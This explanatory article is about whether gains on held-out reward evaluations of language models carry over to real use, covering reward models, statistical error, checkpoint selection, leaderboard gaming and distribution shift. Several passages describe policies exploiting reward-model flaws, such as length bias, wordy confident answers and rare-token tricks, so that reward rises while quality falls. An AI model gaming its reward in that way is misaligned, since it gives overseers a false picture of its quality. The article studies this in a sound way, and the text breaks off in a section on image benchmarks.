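# Do gains on a held-out reward evaluation predict better real-world performance?

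## What does a held-out reward evaluation measure?

A held-out reward evaluation scores a language model on prompts that its developers kept out of training. The model writes an output for each prompt, an automatic scorer gives each output a number (the reward), and the developers average the numbers. This average is only indirect evidence of people's experience of using the model, but developers usually take a higher average as a sign that a newer version will serve people better than the older one.

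The practice comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things out and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earns more reward. Researchers call this behaviour a policy. A language model's policy is a rule that produces outputs for prompts. The reward is easy to write down for a board game, but nobody has a formula for a good summary or good advice, so developers collect human judgments, train a second model to predict them, and use its scores as the reward. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the release of ChatGPT made famous, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026).

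Summarisation is a small-scale example of the whole procedure. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They filtered a large collection down to 123,169 posts, each with a short summary by its author, and held out about 5% (roughly 6,000).

### Making a reward model

A reward model is trained on comparisons, in which a paid labeller reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better summary. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 of these comparisons, with summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the people who wrote the posts. To build the reward model, they took a language model that could already summarise and added a small output layer that turns a post and a summary into one number.

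What ties that number to the labellers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring item $i$ to item $j$ depends only on the difference:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average over all comparisons of

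$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $x$ is the post, $y_c$ the summary that the labeller chose and $y_r$ the one the labeller rejected. This loss is 0.31 when the chosen summary leads by one point, 0.69 when the two are level, and 1.31 when the chosen summary trails by one. Training therefore pushes the scores apart in the direction of the human choice, hardest where the reward model has the order wrong.

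The formula uses only the difference between two scores. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score therefore changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the Reddit posters' own summaries averaged 0. A rise in reward can be interpreted only when the same reward model has scored both policies on the same prompts.

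### Pushing the reward up

Developers can use a finished reward model to change the policy, or merely to filter what the policy writes.

Changing it is the job of reinforcement learning. The policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (PPO, in the Reddit study) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not maximise the raw score. They maximised

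$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the policy it started from. If the new policy gives a summary 20 times the probability that the old one gave it, the logarithm is about 3 and the penalty is $3\beta$. Averaged over the new policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new output distribution has moved from the old, and the whole term goes by the name of KL penalty. It has two purposes. One is to stop the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. The other is to keep its summaries similar to those the reward model met in training, since nobody can vouch for the scores of summaries unlike any that the labellers saw.

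Filtering needs no further training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lambert gives a toy table of scores for five prompts with four outputs each. The first prompt's outputs score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, so the first output is selected. Selection alone raises the mean score from 0.51 for all 20 outputs to 0.76 for the five selected.

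### A gain of 0.20

Suppose a team trains its summariser further against a reward model and wants to know whether the new version is better. It takes 100 held-out posts, has both versions summarise each one, and scores all 200 summaries with the reward model, leaving out the KL term. For post $i$ the difference is

$$d_i = r(x_i, y_i^{\text{new}}) - r(x_i, y_i^{\text{old}})$$

The 100 differences have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 1.0.

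Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of exactly 0.20 on every post would correspond to a 55% chance that a labeller prefers the new summary. The differences vary from post to post, and if they follow a bell curve, the average chance is nearer 54% and the new version scores *lower* than the old one on about 42 of the 100 posts. So the improvement is modest even if the reward model is completely accurate.

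### Three meanings of "held-out"

A held-out reward evaluation most commonly tests a model on new prompts with the same scorer that was used in training. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how training improves reasoning, defines the training objective as the expected reward summed over the training prompts, and gives the same objective on held-out prompts as the main way to evaluate models. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, uses such a score to choose among checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. It generates new examples, removes any that also occur in the training data, grades every checkpoint with the judge that defined the training reward, and keeps the most accurate one. The "held-out" curve for Amazon's chat model in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also shows the reward that training was maximising.

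Testing on new prompts protects against memorisation. During training, a policy sees the same posts repeatedly and can learn a phrase that scores well on one particular post. This raises its training reward without changing how it handles other posts. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warns of checkpoints that look strong on training reward and do poorly afterwards. It notes that a held-out set would remedy this but requires extra computation and data that a team may not have. If the reward also rises on posts the policy has never seen, the policy must have learned something general about what earns reward.

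That something can be a fault in the scorer. Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward model was biased towards longer summaries. A policy trained against such a model can learn to write at greater length. It will then do so on every new post, and every new post will get a higher score. In symbols, suppose one could put true quality $q$ on the same scale as the reward and write $r = q + e$, with $e$ for the reward model's error. The summariser's gain then splits into two parts:

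$$0.20 = \Delta q + \Delta e$$

Memorisation shows up as a gap between the averages on training posts and held-out posts. A fault that applies to all posts raises both averages equally and creates no gap, so the whole 0.20 could be $\Delta e$.

Best-of-n sampling shows that held-out reward can rise without any improvement in the outputs. If a reward model's scores were random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, keeping the highest-scoring of four outputs would raise the average held-out reward by about 1.03 on any set of prompts. That is five times the summariser's gain, yet the outputs would be no better than before. Lambert distinguishes overfitting from a flawed reward in the same way. In overfitting, the training and held-out scores diverge, although they measure the same task on different data. With a flawed reward, the policy does generalise, but "the metric itself was never quite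 right".

"Held-out" can also describe comparisons instead of prompts. Developers set aside some of the labellers' choices, train the reward model on the rest, and measure its accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the higher score to the summary the labeller chose. This can reveal faults in the reward model that new prompts alone cannot, but it doesn't test any particular policy. Accuracy also depends only on the order within each pair, so a rare but enormous overestimate counts no more than a mistake on a near tie. And because the pairs come from policies that existed at the time of labelling, a policy trained later may write kinds of summaries that the test doesn't include.

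Finally, an evaluation can hold out the judge. The policy writes outputs for new prompts, and a person or model that played no part in training compares them with outputs from another source. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare their policies' summaries with those the Reddit authors wrote. A change in $e$ can help the policy in such a test only if the new judge makes the same mistakes.

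How well a held-out judge catches a reward model's quirks depends on where the judge came from. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split one set of human preferences in half and trained two reward models, one to optimise against and one to test with. The second model catches quirks that the first picked up from its half of the data, but not a preference that runs through all the labels, because it learned the same preference. Human judges whom the same project has hired and instructed are less likely to share the reward model's quirks, though they may still share the preferences of the people whose choices trained it.

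*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) reports both kinds of score for one training run. Its method trains chat models of 1 to 8 billion parameters with fewer preference labels, which come from a large reward model (the "oracle") instead of people. The main measure is a held-out win rate, the share of new prompts on which the oracle scores the trained model's answer above the initial model's. The prompts are new, but the scorer is the same one that supplied the training labels. The paper also reports win rates at three checkpoints on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark with an external judge. Only the AlpacaEval results could show that the models had learned to score well with the oracle in ways that another judge would not reward.

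### From a measured gain to a gain in use

Concluding from the summariser's 0.20 that anyone benefits requires four inferences: from the 100 posts to all posts of that kind, from those posts to other inputs, from the reward to human judgment, and from human judgment to results in use. Any one of these can fail even if the others hold.

A different sample of 100 posts would have given a different average. A second run on the same posts might too, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. Stiennon and colleagues removed this randomness from their final evaluations by always taking the most probable next word-piece. The summariser's differences have a spread five times their mean, so chance could account for a good part of the gain. Reporting the best of thirty checkpoints scored on the same 100 posts makes the problem worse, because the best score partly reflects luck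 that will not recur on new posts. *PragReST* therefore keeps its test benchmarks entirely out of the choice of checkpoint.

Even a precise held-out average over Reddit posts measures reward only on Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with poster-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and they filtered the held-out posts the same way. People will use a summariser on contracts, medical letters and news stories. What the policy learned may not help on such texts, and the reward model may also score their summaries less accurately, because it was trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries. Scoring summaries of held-out contracts with the same reward model would not distinguish these two failures, but human ratings could. Stiennon and colleagues did have labellers rate news summaries written by policies trained only on Reddit.

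$\Delta e$ undermines the inference from reward to human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues say their reward model reproduced the labellers' judgments imperfectly because it had limited capacity and learned from a small number of comparisons, which covered a narrow range of summaries. Such errors need not have much effect on a comparison of average rewards if they fall evenly on both versions of the summariser. They matter when the policy can learn to produce them, because reinforcement learning favours whatever scores well, including outputs that the reward model overrates. Lambert lists wordy, confident answers that are no more helpful, and repetitions of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. Enough of this leads to over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while true quality levels off and then falls.

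Even if labellers in a controlled setting prefer the new summaries, users may not. RLHF as a whole, Lambert writes, rests on the assumption that labellers' ratings mirror what users want. Even labellers and researchers can disagree. Stiennon and colleagues cite an earlier project whose labellers rated its summaries highly while its researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore gave their own labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, which brought them close to the researchers' view that a good summary faithfully conveys the post to someone who reads nothing else. A user may have different needs. For example, a support worker who reads summaries of complaints all day needs them never to invent a detail, but a summariser can win 54% of comparisons while inventing details more often than the version it replaced.

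## How much can a small held-out set show?

The team can estimate how far the average gain of 0.20 is likely to be from the true gain using only the spread of the summariser's 100 differences. This works if the posts are a fair sample and the team looks at the result only once, but both conditions are often unmet.

### The error in one comparison

Take one version's average reward first. If the posts are independent random draws, the average has a standard error of

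$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward from post to post and $n$ is the number of posts. The standard error is the typical distance between the sample's average and the average over all posts of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it beside every evaluation score, and treats the questions in a test as draws from a much larger population of questions that nobody sees.

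Suppose each version's rewards have a standard deviation of 1.2, so each average has a standard error of 0.12. If the two versions had summarised different posts, their errors would be independent, and the difference between the averages would have a standard error of $\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.12^2} = 0.17$. A gain of 0.20 would then be only slightly larger than its standard error, which is weak evidence of a real difference.

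But both versions summarised the same posts, and a post that is awkward to summarise tends to lower both rewards. Subtracting the old reward from the new one, post by post, cancels this shared difficulty:

$$\text{Var}(d) = \text{Var}(r_{\text{new}}) + \text{Var}(r_{\text{old}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(r_{\text{new}}, r_{\text{old}})$$

If the two sets of rewards have a correlation of 0.65, the variance of the differences is about 1.0, as in the example, and not 2.88. The standard error of the gain falls to $1.0/\sqrt{100} = 0.10$, and the 95% confidence interval is

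$$0.20 \pm 1.96 \times 0.10 = 0.004 \text{ to } 0.396$$

If the team repeated the evaluation many times with fresh posts, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true average difference.

This interval excludes zero, so the gain is barely statistically significant by the usual convention. If the difference for a single post had been 0 instead of 1, the average would have been 0.19 and the interval would have included zero. The data fit a true gain of 0.01 as well as one of 0.39.

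### More outputs or more prompts?

Each version picks its words partly at random, so some of the spread in the differences has nothing to do with the posts. Miller splits the variance accordingly. If each version writes $K$ summaries of every post and the team averages their rewards,

$$\text{Var}(d) = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{old}}^2}{K}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the *expected* difference across posts, and each $\sigma^2$ is the average variance among one version's summaries of the same post.

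Suppose that $\omega^2$ is 0.4 and each $\sigma^2$ is 0.3. One summary per post gives a total variance of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.10. Ten summaries per post give 0.46 and 0.068. Even a million would only lower the standard error to 0.063, because there are still only 100 posts. Adding posts shrinks both parts of the variance, so if a new post costs no more than another summary of an old one, the team should buy the new post.

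Sampling several answers to each post can still help a lot when posts are scarce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured how much variance comes from differences between questions and how much from randomness in the answers, using many public tests scored as right or wrong. In paired comparisons, randomness in the answers usually contributed more. On MATH500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from randomness in the answers. On HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance in an unpaired test with one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaged answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from correctness tests, so the balance could be different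 for reward model scores.

Always taking the most probable next word-piece, as Stiennon and colleagues did, removes the $\sigma^2$ terms without repeated sampling, but it also changes the policy under test and may not reduce the total variance. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. With random answers, the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. If the model always gives its likelier answer, every question becomes a certain success or a certain failure, and the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, but repeated sampling can no longer reduce any of it. Wang found much the same on a test of code understanding, where a lower randomness setting moved noise from the answers to the questions and left the total roughly unchanged.

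### Prompts that resemble one another

The formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ assumes that results on different prompts are independent. Held-out prompts often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several posts from one forum. If the new summariser does well on one post about a landlord dispute, it will probably do well on the next one too.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For a paired comparison it is

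$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

where $c$ runs over the groups and $\bar d$ is the average difference. The deviations are summed within each group before squaring, so deviations in the same direction reinforce each other and deviations in opposite directions cancel. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered standard error of a model's score was three times the ordinary one.

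A simpler rule from survey research is useful for planning. If every group has $m$ prompts and the scores within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$. Suppose the summariser's 100 posts came from 20 forums, with five posts each and a correlation of just 0.1. The standard error would rise from 0.10 to 0.118, and the interval would run from −0.03 to 0.43, so the gain would no longer be statistically significant.

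Similarity between problems can greatly reduce how much a held-out set shows. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, used a benchmark that generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, it was 9.2 points. The width of the ordinary 95% interval barely changed, so in the second design the interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. Scores within a template had a correlation of about 0.74, so by the survey formula the 100 problems carried about as much information as 13 independent ones.

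With so few groups, an interval corrected for clustering can still be too narrow. Qiu tried the usual correction, resampling whole templates from the evaluated set, but it reached only 85% coverage because ten templates are too few to show reliably how much templates vary. Widening the interval with a correlation estimated from other questions raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults from 12 code repositories, where 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. A team therefore needs to know where its prompts came from as well as how many it has.

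### One training run

All these formulas treat the two versions of the summariser as fixed, which is fine if the team only wants to know which of two existing models earns more reward. But teams often want to know whether a training *method* works, and then the new version is one of many that the method could have produced. A different random seed would have changed the order of the training posts and the summaries that the policy tried out, and training would have produced a different model.

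If the true gain varies between runs with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the variance of the measured gain, as an estimate of the method's average gain, is

$$\tau^2 + \frac{s_d^2}{n}$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the per-post differences. With $\tau = 0.10$, the summariser's standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.14, and the interval becomes −0.08 to 0.48. More posts reduce only the second term. Worse, a single run contains no information about $\tau$ at all, since whatever luck the run had affects every post it summarises. The only way to learn the size of $\tau$ is to train again.

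As Wang points out, a plot of held-out reward over one training run shows none of the noise from the choice of questions, because every checkpoint is scored on the same ones. A new version can lead at every step because the questions happen to suit it. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints does reduce the noise from randomness in the answers. In one of Wang's comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, the gap between two models trained differently from the same checkpoint was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (2025) reports a smaller benefit across 30 tasks, where averaging over checkpoints improved decisions based on comparisons of small models by 2.4%.

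Wang also compared models that differ only in their training seed. If the seed had no real effect, about 5% of pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. More pairs than that differed on one question-answering test, and fewer did on a sentence-completion test. Variation between runs can be real on one measure and negligible on another, so a team can't be very confident in a value of $\tau$ taken from a different evaluation.

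### How large a gain can the set detect?

Before running an evaluation, a team can ask what it would be able to find. The result counts as significant if the measured gain exceeds 1.96 standard errors. Measured gains scatter around the true one, so for 80% of them to clear that line, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. This gives the minimum detectable effect:

$$\delta = (1.96 + 0.84) \times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times 0.10 = 0.28$$

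The summariser's evaluation was too small for the gain it found. If the true gain is exactly 0.20, a test with 100 posts has only about an even chance of reaching significance. Turning the formula round gives the number of posts needed for 80% power, as the probability of detecting a true effect is called:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\, s_d^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 1.0}{0.04} = 196$$

Halving the detectable effect takes four times as many posts.

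| Posts | Standard error | 95% interval, plus or minus | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 196 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 6,000 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.036 |

The last row roughly matches the number of posts that Stiennon and colleagues held out. Scoring a summary with a reward model takes little compute, so a team with that many posts has no good reason to stop at 100. Prompts are harder to find in specialised fields, which makes it worthwhile to sample several answers per prompt. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, with plausible assumptions about how two models differ, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller suggests that new tests include at least 1,000 questions, roughly the number needed to detect a three-point difference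 when randomness in the answers plays no part.

Human comparisons need much larger samples. A win rate near 50% has a standard deviation of about 0.5 per comparison, so 100 comparisons give a standard error of five percentage points. A result of 55 wins out of 100 is compatible with anything from 45% to 65%. To tell a true win rate of 55% from 50% with 80% power takes

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 780$$

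comparisons. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would turn the summariser's 0.20 into a win rate of only about 54%, and detecting that takes more than 1,200. So 196 posts are enough to establish the gain in reward, while confirming it with human judges takes about six times as many. The reason is that a single vote records which summary won and nothing about the margin. There are ways to stretch a small number of human labels by combining them with proxy scores, but a team that simply asks 100 people which summary they prefer will usually learn nothing about a gain of this size.

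For a long time, researchers tested models on too few examples. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated the smallest improvements that could be reliably detected on GLUE, then a standard collection of language-understanding tests. On the smallest test, with 147 examples, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 points for the difference to be detectable. Papers that claimed a record on that test reported an average improvement of 1.7 points. On a test with 1,725 examples, the detectable difference was 1.6 points and the average reported improvement was 0.6. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements they surveyed came from comparisons with adequate statistical power.

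Human evaluations were no better at detecting small differences. Card and colleagues collected 117 rating-scale comparisons from 41 papers at a 2019 conference. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. In simulations with realistic variation among raters and items, 100 items with three raters each were enough to reliably detect only large differences, of 0.2 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

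A small test can miss a real improvement, and it tends to exaggerate the improvements it does find. Suppose the summariser's true gain is 0.10. With 100 posts, only a measured gain of at least 0.196 is significant. That happens about 17% of the time, and the average of those significant results is 0.25. A team that reports only significant gains would therefore, on average, report this gain as two and a half times its true size. Card and colleagues give this as a reason to doubt that significant gains on GLUE's small tests would hold up on new data of the same kind.

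### Where the bell curve fails

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the bell curve. By the central limit theorem, averages of many independent scores closely follow a bell curve, almost regardless of how the individual scores are distributed. With few scores, the approximation can be bad. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators should stop using this approximation for sets of fewer than a few hundred examples.

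Their evidence is a simulation of right-or-wrong tests with a known true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the average moves, also gave intervals that were too narrow. The problem is worst for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all of 20 questions correctly, the usual formula $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$ gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100%.

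Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives to the ordinary methods for putting an interval around a single score. The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy under which the observed result would not be surprising. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The Bayesian alternative assumes at first that all accuracies are equally likely, then updates on the results, and it gives nearly the same range in this example. In the simulations, the ordinary methods failed when two models answered the same few questions or when the questions came in groups, even with the textbook corrections. Only Bayesian methods that modelled the pairing or the grouping had about the right coverage in those cases.

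The Wilson interval is almost identical to the ordinary one for 55 wins out of 100, but the two are very different for rare failures. If a labeller checks 100 summaries and finds no invented details, the ordinary interval puts the rate of such errors at exactly zero, while the Wilson interval allows a true rate of up to 3.7%.

These methods don't apply to reward differences, which aren't right-or-wrong scores. The textbook correction replaces 1.96 with a value from the t-distribution, because the team had to estimate the spread as well as the mean. With 100 posts, the value is 1.98 and the summariser's interval becomes 0.002 to 0.398. With ten posts, the value is 2.26. The correction still assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve, which may not be true if the reward model occasionally gives an extremely high score.

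### Picking the best of 20 checkpoints

Teams rarely make just one comparison. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) re-examined a published table of nine models' scores on a knowledge test. Ranking nine models implies 36 pairwise comparisons. After a correction for that number, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, even with 14,042 questions. The table gave only total scores, so Chandrahas could not run a paired test, which might have separated some of these neighbours.

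The problem is harder when the team uses the scores to choose a checkpoint. Suppose it saves 20 checkpoints during training, all exactly as good as the old summariser, and each measured gain has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the centre, so the highest-scoring checkpoint will look about 0.19 better than the old version, which is almost as large as the gain of 0.20. There is about a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 will pass the threshold for a significant improvement.

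In practice the errors are not independent, because all the checkpoints summarise the same posts and the team compares them with the same old summaries. If those 100 posts happen to suit the new training method, they raise all 20 scores together, and this does not help one checkpoint overtake another. Only the part of the error that differs between checkpoints does that. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected illusion shrinks to

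$$0.19 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

which is 0.13 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.06 for 0.9. Checkpoints from one run tend to write similar summaries, so the true figure for a real project may well be at the lower end. The shared part of the error is still present in the winner's score, though. It no longer pushes the score upwards on average, but it can still make the gain over the old version look larger or smaller than it is.

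Choosing by held-out reward can still be sensible. Suppose the checkpoints' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and the measurement errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. The winner will then look about 0.26 better than the average checkpoint but will really be about 0.13 better, so the team has made a good choice but overestimates the gain.

Using a separate set of posts that played no part in the choice fixes the estimate. *PragReST* keeps its test benchmarks separate in this way. Splitting the 100 posts in half would raise the standard error of the final comparison to 0.14, so holding out more posts from the start is much better.

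### Using the same posts again and again

Teams also try variations on settings that scored well and check them on the same held-out posts, so each new policy depends on earlier scores. This adaptive use can bias the scores more than picking the best policy from a fixed list does.

A contest to predict 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels shows why. An entrant who submits 100 lists of random guesses can expect the best list to score about 54%. Reversing every list that scored below half and then taking a majority vote over all 100 does better. After the reversals, each list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than not, and the vote combines these small advantages into a score of about 60%, though it would still be right only half the time on new examples.

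*The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a way to answer many adaptive questions with one held-out set. The analyst never sees the held-out data. For each question, such as the average score of a new model, a program computes the answer on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the program returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out examples. If they disagree, the analyst has overfitted, and the program returns the held-out answer with random noise added. Each noisy answer uses up part of a fixed budget, so an analyst who rarely overfits can ask a great many questions. The method protects against overfitting to the held-out examples, but not against a fault in the reward model that affects all posts alike.

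Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for public competitions, where entrants mainly want to know whether they have beaten their own best score. The organiser scores each entry on the held-out data. If the score beats the entrant's previous best by at least a set margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old score. Entrants never see small fluctuations, so they cannot build on them. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, an entrant can improve by the margin only a limited number of times, which also limits how much information leaks out.

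With $k$ entries and $n$ examples, Blum and Hardt prove that the worst error of the published best score grows no faster than

$$\left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

up to a constant factor. If the organiser publishes every score, as the competition site Kaggle did with limited rounding, the worst error grows with $\sqrt{k}$. No method can do better than $\sqrt{\log k / n}$. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts if one entrant secretly holds several.

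The guarantee is of little use to a team with 100 posts. Ignoring the constant, the bound for 20 entries is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1 with 100 examples, and still 0.07 with 10,000. But this is a worst-case bound, which holds even when entrants try to game the system.

Ordinary use of a held-out set has been much less harmful. Kaggle splits its hidden data in two, shows scores on one part on a public leaderboard during the competition, and uses the other part once, for the final ranking. The gap between the two scores shows how much the entrants overfitted. Blum and Hardt examined one such competition and found little overfitting, with errors on the public leaderboard generally no larger than chance would produce. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, made the same comparison for more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence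 of substantial overfitting in most of them. Entrants were mostly trying to build good models, and a real improvement usually raises both scores.

Chatbot Arena, a less reassuring case, is a website where people submit a prompt, read two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley–Terry model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena let some companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena.

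To see how much selection alone could achieve, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable, but it was enough to place four other models between the copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. The paper also simulates the benefit of testing many variants, but its estimates are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another, so the experiment with identical copies is better evidence.

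These findings are consistent with the ones from Kaggle. Selection on the Arena produced errors of the size expected from chance, but the competitors were so close together that these errors determined their order, and there was no second set of votes to correct the published score. A team has the same problem if it picks the best of 20 checkpoints on 100 posts and reports the winner's score on those posts. If it used thousands of posts and a separate final test, its situation would be like Kaggle's.

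Singh and colleagues found another effect that more test data from the same source would not expose. They fine-tuned a model on mixtures with increasing shares of Arena conversations. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. The model had learned to handle the kind of prompt that Arena users write, so it would have shown the gain on a fresh sample of Arena prompts too.

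## Do gains on held-out prompts carry over to other inputs?

Developers usually make a held-out set by shuffling their prompts and setting some aside. Every prompt is equally likely to be held out, so the held-out prompts are a fair sample of the source that supplied the training prompts. If the new summariser earns 0.20 more reward on a large random sample of Reddit posts, it should earn about 0.20 more on unsampled posts that passed the same filters.

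A random split does not make the held-out posts resemble what users will submit. Users may write about other topics, paste in much longer documents, or still be using the summariser in two years, when people write about different things. A random split also puts posts from the same forum, and perhaps by the same author, in both the training and held-out sets. Holding out whole forums, or every post after a certain date, makes a harder test that is closer to real use.

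A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it later receives. Held-out prompts from the training source are "in-distribution", and prompts from elsewhere are "out-of-distribution".

Even a change in the mix of familiar posts can reverse a gain. Suppose 80 of the team's 100 posts ask for relationship advice and 20 are about something else. The new summariser gains 0.30 on the relationship posts and loses 0.20 on the rest:

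$$0.8 \times 0.30 + 0.2 \times (-0.20) = 0.20$$

If only 30% of what users submit is about relationships, the same policy with the same scores gives

$$0.3 \times 0.30 + 0.7 \times (-0.20) = -0.05$$

A team that knows the mix of inputs its users send can reweight the held-out scores in this way. But with 20 posts the standard error is about 0.22, so the team couldn't tell whether the loss on other topics was real. Reweighting also doesn't help with contracts if the held-out set contains none.

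### Two gaps

Memorisation creates a gap between training and held-out reward. Something similar happened in the supervised stage of Amazon's Rufus-Air, where the training measure was prediction error instead of reward. Chang and colleagues went through their training data three times. The error fell from 0.42 at the end of the first pass to 0.38 and then 0.34 as training repeated the same examples, but scores on outside tests levelled off during the first pass and then varied only within the noise. The team started the next stage from a checkpoint on that plateau instead of the last one.

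A further gap can open between held-out prompts and prompts from another source. Write $R_P$ for a policy's average reward on held-out Reddit posts, $R_Q$ for its average on contracts, and $g = R_P - R_Q$ for the gap. The gain on contracts is then

$$\Delta R_Q = \Delta R_P - (g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{old}})$$

A gain on Reddit posts can carry over completely to contracts even if the summariser scores much lower on contracts, as long as training doesn't widen the gap. Suppose the old summariser averages 0.50 on Reddit posts and −0.30 on contracts, a gap of 0.80. If the new one averages 0.70 and −0.10, the gap is still 0.80 and the whole gain of 0.20 has carried over. If it instead averages 0.70 and −0.35, the gap has grown to 1.05 and the new summariser is slightly worse on contracts than the old one.

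A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so the size of the gap on its own means very little. Chang and colleagues used one reward model to score several public collections of human preferences. Answers that people *preferred* in HH-RLHF, a collection of short conversations, averaged −4.23, while answers that people *rejected* in a collection from Chatbot Arena averaged 12.08. Subtracting the old policy's gap from the new one's removes any such offset, so the equation for the gain still works.

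### Rebuilding the image tests

The best early evidence on whether gains carry over comes from image classifiers, which researchers had compared for years on the same public test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of two of those test sets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand). They tried to reproduce how the original images were collected, so the new sets should have been about as close to the old ones as possible.

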